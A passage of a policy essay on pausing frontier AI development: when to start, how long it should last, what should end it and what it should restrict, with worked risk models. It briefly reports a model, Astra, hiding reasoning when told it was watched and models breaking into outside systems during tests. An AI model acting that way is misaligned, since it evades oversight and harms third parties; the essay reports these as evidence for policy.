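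Others doubted that a first pause would make a second easier. They compared it to the COVID-19 lockdowns, which many people came to resent and which may have made them less willing to accept similar measures in another pandemic. But lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas people could keep using existing AI models during a pause in training. Another reader thought that pausing when risk is low might discredit the idea, particularly if it let China catch up. This reader put the chance that an early pause would help a later one at about 50%, which is reasonable given that nobody has tried a general pause.

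People who want to wait also worry about a public backlash if a pause begins and AI then doesn't seem very dangerous. Grace thinks the American public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to change its course, and that seeing institutions control it would make people more active. It's hard to know who is right, because people who support a pause in a survey could turn against it if it had serious economic costs.

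The last reason Grace considers against pausing now is that models aren't dangerous yet. She replies that some seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting until people are confident of the danger would mean starting very late. Tests of OpenAI's Astra support her. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

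Unclear results are a problem for anyone who wants to wait for clearer evidence. A conditional pause needs a result that triggers it, and a company that wants to continue can dispute an unclear result.

Alexander had argued that promises to pause only if other companies do must be easier to obtain than an immediate pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disagrees, arguing that to keep such a promise a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence, including guesses about how its competitors will behave, and that companies rarely do that. He thinks a company could more easily stop its capability research (by its own definition), move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody else followed.

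According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports trying for a global pause but objects to asking companies and countries to stop regardless of what others do, because that would leave the world worse prepared if the global pause never happened.

### Whether a later pause would be harder

In 2023, the anonymous researcher expected people to become more willing to pause as AI improved. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that pausing would also become more difficult. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. This AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, so companies would lobby much harder to continue development.

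A later pause would also be harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more, because capability gains are easy to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. A government can find a team of people with doctorates, but secret research becomes much harder to catch if one person with access to a good model can do the same work.

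This is a serious objection to waiting for better AI assistants, because the abilities that make them useful to safety researchers also make a pause harder to maintain. But a pause that begins now and lasts many years could face an enforcement problem as bad as the one Dickens expects once AI reaches human level. Calero points out that overhang makes a limit on capabilities easier and more rewarding to break.

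Dickens also doubts that a careful company would stop at the last minute to use its lead for safety work. Its managers would have to accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain one. Stopping would ruin their profits and might let a competitor build the dangerous system instead, while continuing might kill everyone. He thinks they would be under too much pressure to judge the risk properly. The essay *stop ai now* (June 2026) similarly argues that the people building AI already say they would like to slow down if they could, so it isn't clear that they will be able to when a model turns out to be dangerous.

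OpenAI's training pause in August is some evidence against this, since the company did stop work on a model it considered dangerous, but it resumed within weeks. A pause long enough to solve alignment would be much more expensive, and would come when the models were worth more.

The public already dislikes AI, and Dickens admits that mass unemployment might create enough political pressure to outweigh the economic reasons to continue developing it. He hopes it will, but wouldn't rely on it, partly because human-level AI could change society so much that nobody can predict which plans would still work. He also grants that by the time governments are ready to pause, AI may already be at human level.

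Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI more than necessary. She argues that the harm from too much regulation, including from the most likely mistake of slowing AI by accident, would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they never get warm again.

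Critics cite nuclear power to argue that a temporary restriction can become permanent, because a regulator whose only job is to prevent accidents has no reason to let a technology go ahead. For someone who thinks AI poses a 1% risk, a permanent pause would be worse than continuing. Grace's comparison assumes that the fire is already burning, so it will persuade only people who already think the danger is high.

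### Preparing to stop

Many people favor something between halting development today and waiting until the danger is obvious. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that companies should slow down aggressively when AI reaches about the level of an Automated Coder. Some of its members thought that doing so immediately would clearly be good in expectation, while others thought it would be neutral or weakly good. They all wanted to try a moderate slowdown right away, so that governments and companies would learn how to manage a stronger one.

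They disagreed partly because they expected an Automated Coder to arrive at different times. The project's median estimates ranged from 2027 to 2030. In practice, reaching this milestone means that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project explains how it forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one, and assumes that the resulting number doubles at regular intervals. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates a twofold speedup today, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speedup for an Automated Coder. The number then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

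The wait depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's employees estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast, which the project suspects is too high. With that figure and a doubling time of three and a half months, which the project calculated from the employees' answers, the wait is only about nine months. METR measured a speedup of at most 1.2 times, which it thinks is too low. With that figure and the five-month doubling time, the wait is about 33 months. Someone who wants to pause at the Automated Coder could therefore reasonably expect it to be anywhere from a few months to almost three years away, and the extrapolation may be wrong.

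The AI Futures Project gave arguments for both starting now and waiting. Slowing early mostly delays the Automated Coder, and does less to lengthen the more dangerous period after it. It might also reduce the American lead over China. On the other hand, if American security is poor but improving, slowing early could prevent China from stealing a very capable model. Governments that plan to wait might also change their minds, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before they agree that the Automated Coder has arrived.

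By December the project's public position had moved towards starting a pause now. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. This plan uses an early pause for diplomacy, so its success depends less on what safety researchers achieve in the first few months.

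The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt that could last decades, and has concentrated on making one possible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere. For example, officials would need to know where the large collections of AI chips are and who has the authority to order a shutdown. Building the Off Switch wouldn't require anyone to stop work now or to agree on how dangerous AI is.

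The Off Switch could have several levels, from a shutdown in one country to a worldwide halt. If a system is already causing danger, Barnett and Scher expect an emergency response first, then a pause of months or years to work out a lasting arrangement. They don't settle when to use the switch. A false alarm would be expensive, but they argue that the decision has to anticipate future capabilities, because humanity loses if it uses the switch too late.

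Governments have limited time to prepare an Off Switch, because it works only while they can find everyone capable of building dangerous AI. If a company published a model that greatly sped up AI research, or thieves stole one and spread it widely, there might be too many developers to stop. Barnett and Scher leave open how widely AI could spread before this happened.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also asked for tools to slow development, not for an immediate pause. In October, more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, made a more specific proposal. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. They told Nautilus that this could sustain a pause for about ten years. Data centres are already full of chips that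 can train models, so a plan like this would have to begin well before developers need to stop.

Preparing for a pause while development continues would preserve access to better models and answer part of Grace's objection that nobody can stop at short notice. One reader of her June argument took this position, saying that good plans for verifying a pause were urgent but that he expected the best time to pause to be more than a year away. But governments can develop the means to pause and still not use them. Calero mentions the opposite risk, that a government with the power to slow AI would use it even when something else would work better.

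### How the reason for a pause affects its date

If the aim is to buy time, the best time to start a pause is when research during it would achieve the most, which may be later than today. In Gan's model, waiting is better only if both stronger AI makes research more productive and what people learned earlier would have lost its value by the time they needed it.

If the aim is to avoid a dangerous period, the pause has to begin before that period does. Someone worried about a confrontation between governments would pause before it starts, however useful current models are for research, and someone worried about AI automating AI research would pause before AI can do that. Pausing even earlier doesn't avoid more of the danger, but it delays the benefits of AI.

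Buying time and avoiding dangerous periods can lead to nearly the same date for starting a pause, because the critical window comes just before the danger. The two aims conflict when the most useful AI assistants are also dangerous. Someone who wants to buy time might wait for the Automated Coder and then spend a year using it for safety research, while someone who thinks automated research is the dangerous period would want to stop before anyone builds one.

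Both dates are hard to choose without knowing when the danger begins. In another invented example, a six-month halt started today produces 1 unit of useful safety research, and each month of waiting adds 0.1 units because the models improve. The danger begins after 6, 12, 18 or 24 months, each equally likely. A halt that starts after the danger has begun produces nothing.

| When the halt starts | Research if it is in time | Chance that it is in time | Average research |
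|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Just before month 6 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 |
| Just before month 12 | 2.2 | 75% | 1.65 |
| Just before month 18 | 2.8 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Just before month 24 | 3.4 | 25% | 0.85 |

On average, the danger starts at month 15. Someone who knew it would begin then would wait almost 15 months and get about 2.5 units of research. Someone who is uncertain should stop much earlier. Without a penalty for entering the danger unprepared, stopping at month 12 is slightly better than stopping at month 6, but it carries a one-in-four chance of being too late. Even a small penalty makes month 6 the better choice, and someone who mainly wants to avoid the danger would also choose month 6.

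Waiting is still better than stopping today in this example, because nobody thinks the danger could begin within six months. If there were a substantial chance that it had already begun, the best time to stop would be now. Clear warning signs would also change the result, because developers who could reliably see the danger a few months ahead could wait for the signs and stop then, as in a conditional pause. The difficulty of testing Astra is therefore a reason to stop earlier, even if Astra is harmless.

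Governments also have to decide earlier because a pause takes time to arrange. The AI Futures Project calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario of how AI might develop. If a halt had to start by then and took six months to arrange, governments would need to decide by about the end of 2026.

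## How long should a pause last, and what should end it?

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is prepared for a halt lasting decades. They disagree partly because they expect safety research to progress at very different speeds. The invented example of a halt shows how much the right length depends on that speed.

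### When another month stops being worthwhile

In the example, existing systems add a hazard of 0.01 for each month that developers wait, and later development carries a hazard of 1.386, equivalent to a 75% risk of catastrophe. Research during the pause lowers the later hazard, so waiting another month is worthwhile as long as that month's research lowers it by more than 0.01.

Suppose research halves the later hazard every six months. In the first month it removes about 0.15, fifteen times the roughly 0.01 that waiting adds each month. Research then removes less each month because less hazard is left. It removes 0.0106 in the 24th month but only 0.0095 in the 25th, which is less than waiting adds. Developers should therefore resume after 24 months, when the later hazard has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting level.

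If research during a pause lowers the later hazard, H, at a proportional rate of m a month, and waiting adds w to the total hazard each month, the best length for the pause is ln(mH/w)/m months. If mH is smaller than w, even the first month does more harm than good.

| Time research takes to halve the later hazard | Best length of the halt | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 18% |
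| 6 months | 24 months | 28% |
| 12 months | 36 months | 41% |
| 24 months | 48 months | 56% |
| 48 months | 48 months | 69% |
| 96 months or more | No halt | 75% |

As research gets slower, the best halt first gets longer, because the same work takes more time, and then gets shorter, because the work stops being worth the wait. In this example it peaks at about 51 months. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. Two people who want similar halts may therefore disagree sharply about how fast safety research reduces the hazard. The best halt is 15 months if research halves the hazard every three months, and 21 months if halving it takes 80 months.

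The best length for a pause depends on how dangerous later development is compared with waiting. Someone who thinks both dangers are ten times smaller should choose the same length, though the pause would do much less good. If existing systems were ten times safer but later development were just as dangerous, and research during the pause halved that danger every six months, the best pause would be 44 months instead of 24.

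With research that fast, ending the pause a year too early is worse than ending it a year too late. A 12-month pause leaves a 37% risk and a 36-month pause leaves a 32% risk, compared with 28% for the ideal 24 months.

The formula also assumes that research never slows down, although Carlsmith expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first. If research slows gradually, the pause may need to be longer, and if research stops making progress altogether, developers should resume development at once.

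### Limiting the risk and the delay together

A government that wanted to slow AI development might have to promise both to keep the risk low and to keep the delay short. Gan works out when it could keep both promises. The first limits the hazard in any month. The second limits how many months late any stage of development may arrive, and that limit represents the lead over a rival. The government has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research is.

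In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the total doubles every six months. The model covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as the AI Futures Project's worked example. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

Gan sets a hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month across three companies and a deadline of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just by existing, about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Even if the research uses all the company's compute, each halving takes nearly three months, and the work takes at least 17.2 months.

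Development may last up to 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay), so there is enough time. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum time needed would exceed 30 months and no policy could meet both requirements.

The company also needs compute to develop its models. In the schedule Gan proposes, it uses all its compute for safety research for the first 12 months. It then develops its models as it would have at full speed, but a year later. Because its compute has quadrupled, development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety. The schedule fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any schedule would work.

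The low risk comes only partly from the 12-month pause and depends heavily on what the company does afterwards. In another of Gan's cases, the company also pauses for 12 months but keeps serving customers, then returns to its usual small safety budget. If research is as productive as assumed, that leaves a 15% risk, compared with 2% under Gan's proposed schedule.

Under Gan's schedule, customers go without AI services for 30 months in exchange for this safety. They lose all of the value those services would have had over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. The five-year loss looks small only because Gan assumes that AI services will be far more valuable later. A government would struggle to persuade people to give up AI for two and a half years.

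Better evidence could shorten the pause. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest schedule of this kind would begin with only 7.5 months of pure safety research. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the risk would be about 8%.

A government that sets a ceiling on hazard would also need to limit the total risk. A company that stayed just under the ceiling for all 30 months would run a risk of up to 77%, which is no better than developing at full speed. Gan's schedule does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

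Most of the figures are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months and the 75%. It guesses that the risk would fall to about 40% if companies had to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, checked by outsiders, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard, but nobody has measured the real figure.

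Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful, the proposed schedule fails at the assumed productivity. The 75% risk matters less, because the minimum productivities did not change when Gan reran the scenario with risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and lowered the ceiling to match.

### Why the best pause may be the longest possible one

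Gan considers pauses in which a company stops capability research, keeps a fixed share of its compute on safety, and then continues along the same development path as before. For these pauses, Gan proves that an intermediate length is never better than both not pausing and pausing for as long as the deadline allows.

The invented example favours pauses of intermediate length because it keeps the danger from existing systems constant. In Gan's model, that danger falls as safety research advances, so the risk added by each month of waiting shrinks along with the benefit of another month of research. If the first month is worthwhile, so is every later one. If research in the example halved both hazards every six months, a 24-month pause would leave a 15% risk instead of 28%, and the risk would keep falling towards about 8% for as long as the pause lasted.

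Reality is probably somewhere in between. Researchers can fix a model that a company controls, but they can't fix a stolen copy.

Even a small constant danger that safety research doesn't affect would also limit how long a halt should last. If nuclear war, pandemics and other threats add 0.7% risk a year, as Alexander's pessimistic estimate implies, the best halt in this version of the example lasts 48 months. With Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year, it lasts about 65 months.

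### A date, a safety condition or the end of a danger

Since nobody knows how fast safety research will progress, the rule for ending a pause may matter more than its planned length. The table compares the length of the pause and the total risk under three rules in the original example, where the danger from existing systems stays constant.

| When developers resume | Research halves the later hazard every 6 months | Research halves it every 24 months | Research achieves nothing |
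|---|---|---|---|
| After 24 months | 24 months, 28% | 24 months, 61% | 24 months, 80% |
| When the later hazard has fallen to a sixteenth | 24 months, 28% | 96 months, 65% | Never |
| When another month is no longer worthwhile | 24 months, 28% | 48 months, 56% | No halt, 75% |

A pause that ends on a fixed date is the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether AI is safe. Companies also know when they can resume, which makes them more likely to agree. But people have to choose the date before they know what research will achieve. Amodei's delay of a year or two would cut the risk in the example to between 28% and 37% if research were fast, but only to between 61% and 67% if research took two years to halve the later hazard. His hope that such a short delay could greatly reduce the risk therefore depends on his optimism about safety research.

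A safety condition adjusts to what researchers learn, but it can keep a pause going after it has stopped being useful. If research is slow, the last four years of the 96-month halt in the table do more harm than good. Gan finds a similar trade-off between risk and delay. A company that had to stay under the ceiling would finish 12 months late under the original assumptions, 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. A safety condition fixes the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, the reverse of a set end date.

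The best rule in the table requires people to keep checking whether research is still worth the wait. Bostrom models a similar case, in which developers have an AI ready to launch but don't know whether its risk of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 99% or something in between. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. Under the best policy, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

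Even in Bostrom's model, the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Real tests may be less informative. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers couldn't determine whether it was safe.

A pause meant to avoid a temporary danger should last until the danger ends. Suppose a confrontation between two governments has a one-in-ten chance of ending each month. A six-month pause would expire before the confrontation ended about 53% of the time. The governments would do better to agree that the pause will end when there is a specific sign that the confrontation is over, such as the withdrawal of troops.

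A pause before a dangerous stage of development, such as AI taking over AI research, would never end if people waited for the danger to pass. A pause meant to avoid that danger therefore needs a safety condition to end it too.

### How two pauses in biology ended

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The pause ended after the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if laboratories took precautions that matched the estimated risk, but ruled out the most dangerous ones.

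In October 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

Neither pause had a fixed end date. Both ended because people had agreed on rules for continuing the work, even though the danger had not gone away. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to get back to their experiments, which gave them a reason to finish the rules quickly.

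An AI pause could end similarly if the main problem is careless management of systems that people already know how to control. OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026 ended when the company tightened its precautions. But if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a committee can't solve the problem by writing a procedure, and a pause could last much longer than the three-year funding pause.

### Conditions that could take decades

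The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets much more demanding conditions. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They want it to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

These are two separate requirements. Experts could agree that superintelligence would be safe while the public still didn't want it, for example because people feared for their jobs, and the statement would then keep the ban in place. Requiring public support makes sense if you think a few companies shouldn't make this decision for everyone, though that support isn't evidence of safety. The statement gives no test for either condition. Amodei and the AI Futures Project already disagree about whether the problem needs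 years or much longer, so a broad consensus could take a long time to form.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how governments could implement such a ban. Their draft agreement, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would last indefinitely, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member countries would meet to review it every three years. The United States and China would run the agreement, and any change to its main terms would need the consent of both.

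Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate. They suggest that governments might first want years of success in solving alignment problems and agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. Other conditions could address unemployment or the concentration of power.

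A country could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large collections of AI chips before leaving. Other countries could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make it hard to leave, though North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

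Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that it might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt, since leaders can always shorten it later. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly enough to make a short pause sufficient, because early systems might not be capable of it and more capable ones might not be safe to rely on. They call betting on such a plan an "irresponsible gamble", though they admit it might work.

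*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes both a timetable and a condition for ending the delay. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

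Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, the two governments agree to monitor each other's AI chips. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment in guarded data centres, while people and other AIs monitor them. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, development continues. The plan therefore slows development until the mid-2030s and then halts it for about five years.

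The year 2040 is a guess about when the work will be finished. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that under the plan, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough because a capable, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some training, which would add to the delay.

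He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. With a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people, a few years might be enough. Even if governments follow the plan, he thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. The most important is that the agreement would probably fall apart. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. Chips and methods also keep improving, so people might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment that is too small to monitor. If a pause can't last long, people need to make the most of it, which is why the plan allows AI to reach expert level before stopping.

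Kokotajlo also wants governments to plan for the agreement's collapse. The world would have far more computing power by then, so a renewed race would go faster than if there had been no agreement. He proposes that if the agreement breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built since it was made.

Some readers of the plan wanted a much longer delay. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one wanted to spend the extra time on the kind of human enhancement that Carlsmith discusses. One of the plan's authors replied that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, even if everything went extremely quickly. That is much longer than Alexander expects any agreement to last. Someone who thinks such enhancement is necessary has to believe that a pause can last for generations.

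### Whose lives the calculation counts

In his paper on timing, Bostrom counts only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He favors a delay of no more than a few years in most cases because a pause can't help people who die before it ends.

Once developers have AI that is ready to become superintelligence, he expects weeks or months of very fast safety progress, because researchers can study the real system and get its help. About a year of fast progress would follow, then several years of moderate progress, then very slow progress. If progress follows this pattern, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years.

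Bostrom's answer changes if people can expect to live longer without superintelligence. If medicine were about to reduce age-related decline by 90%, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people would still be alive to benefit. By the same reasoning, people who are old or seriously ill should want an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy, so no single date can suit everyone.

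Someone who counts future generations could want a far longer delay. In an earlier calculation, Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses (and not the Barnett who helped propose the Off Switch), objects in his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the calculation treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that such a long delay wouldn't change what future civilizations value. Most people care about both present and future generations, so neither calculation settles how long they should be willing to wait.

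Bostrom's paper doesn't recommend any policy, but one reader predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for going faster. Bostrom warns that anyone choosing the best date to launch superintelligence would have to consider important factors that he leaves out. The comparison with risky surgery also has a limit, because a patient decides whether to have an operation, while whoever launches superintelligence would take the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would have refused.

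### A pause that never ends

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good, but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

Governments could ban advanced AI outright or regulate it so strictly that the effect is the same. Barnett points to nuclear power in the United States, where building new plants is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the moratorium became part of a plan to close all its plants.

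Barnett argues that governments would probably extend an AI pause. A company might never be able to prove that a model wasn't hiding its intentions, so a rule requiring proof could block development for decades. A longer pause would also create a larger overhang, which would make resuming seem more dangerous. People who wanted to protect their jobs would have a reason to prolong the pause too.

He expected an indefinite pause to become more oppressive over time. Computing gets cheaper, and researchers find ways to train equally capable AI with less of it, so governments would have to watch more and more people. He thought maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he was uncertain. He would prefer even that to an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he saw little firm evidence from real AI systems that one was.

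Barnett relied partly on how well GPT-4 behaved, but in 2026 several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents make it harder to argue that the danger is purely theoretical, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

Barnett's objections also conflict with each other. If every country could become enormously rich by breaking the agreement, as he argues, a pause would be more likely to collapse than to last forever. Alexander worries about the same temptation but expects it to end a pause too soon. The histories they cite include both pauses that ended early and pauses that lasted. The ban on above-ground nuclear tests has lasted since 1963, and few people regret it.

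Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Governments could reduce this risk by making a pause expire after, say, three years unless they vote to renew it. But a political quarrel could then prevent renewal before anyone had made AI safer. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead continue unless the United States and China both agreed to change it. Someone who thinks resuming would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe should prefer a pause that expires automatically, while someone who puts the risk at 50% should prefer one that lasts until governments agree to end it.

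## What should a pause restrict, and does that depend on the reason?

A frontier AI company trains new models, runs experiments, uses its best models to write research code, and serves customers. A pause could stop any of these activities without stopping the others. People who want time for safety work would stop different activities than people who want to avoid a danger.

### What each reason asks for

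Someone who wants to buy time would stop capability research, give the freed compute to safety researchers and keep current models available for study. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow without taking ChatGPT away from anyone, and that researchers could keep studying existing models.

The freed compute matters because much alignment research consists of training models and measuring the results. A quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equaled about 425,000 H100 chips. If those chips stood idle or only served customers, safety researchers would have more months to work but couldn't run any extra experiments.

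A pause meant to avoid a danger should stop whatever causes it, which may be much less than all capability research. If the danger is AI taking over AI research, companies could stop using their newest models to build the next ones and use older tools instead. If the danger is misuse by the public, they could hold back releases, though ChinaTalk doesn't count that as pacing because capabilities keep growing just as fast. For this purpose, it hardly matters what companies do with the freed compute, as long as it isn't dangerous too.

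People who want a pause for different reasons can want opposite things done with the same model. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. That makes sense if the goal is to prevent another attack, but researchers who want to know why agents attack outside systems would learn most from that model. Safety testing can also be dangerous, since the agents broke out during a test of their hacking ability. If a pause moved a company's chips from capability research to such tests without better isolation, another incident could become more likely.

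### Four rules for frontier companies

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on frontier companies: a halt, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, a nine-month lag on the models used for AI research, and a limit on risk. It would start with the halt, which is the easiest to enforce, and then use either the compute minimums or the lag. It would work towards the risk limit, which would be the best of the four if a government could carry it out well.

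The halt would require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. That would leave no compute for safety research, so the halt suits someone who wants to avoid a danger much better than someone who wants to buy time. The project would like to let safety research continue, but that would make the halt harder to enforce. It regards the halt as a stopgap and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

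The compute minimums are at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish the code and results from that 25%. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

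Publishing everything could make the safety research less useful, because companies wouldn't want to run experiments on their best production code if that code then became public. The AI Futures Project would let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies spent it all on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum towards 25% once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress.

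Companies could also abuse the customers' share. An outside firm could pay to run a model, use it to generate training data, and sell the data back to the developer. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A percentage cap also allows more research as companies buy more chips. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so a 5% cap would cut that to a tenth. But its total compute had been doubling roughly every six months, and at that rate 5% of the total would match the original amount after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. On that assumption, the company would be back to the equivalent of its original research compute after about 14 months. It would still have much less than it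 would without the cap, but a government that wanted to keep research compute fixed would have to keep lowering the percentage.

The nine-month lag would let companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. Companies now use their best models internally before releasing them. Under this rule the public would probably have a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. The lag would also delay when an AI could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

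The lag restricts companies more when progress is faster. In a made-up example where models improve by one unit a month, a nine-month lag keeps the AI systems doing research nine units behind the newest model. If progress speeds up to five units a month, the same lag keeps them 45 units behind. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate AI research can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to make little difference.

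Auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily. Someone who wants to buy time would lose a lot without the exemptions, because safety researchers would have to work with AI assistants that are nine months old.

### Where the 1% risk limit comes from

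The last rule would limit risk directly. Each company would have to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below about 1% a month, as estimated by several independent organisations with the same access as the company's employees. The government would combine their estimates into a weighted average.

The AI Futures Project gets the 1% from an example in which 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that a safety-case regime could reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% risk is a cumulative hazard of about 0.51. Dividing that among three companies and 18 months gives about 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1%. The early months would probably be safer than the late ones, so the maximum for any one month would be higher than this average.

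This calculation assumes development takes as long as it would at full speed, but the rule would slow companies down. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, 12 months longer than at full speed, the total risk would be about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company's risk would have to average about 0.6% a month.

Even a 1% monthly risk of AI takeover is very high by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The takeover risk would be about 14,000 times higher per hour, and a takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects companies to struggle to keep the risk that low when AI is improving very fast. They would need advance plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than they expected,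 or a model that tries to get unmonitored access to their data centres. Assessors would also need evidence that managers would follow those plans.

### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for AI legislation. Three would check companies through risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and government pacing of frontier development.

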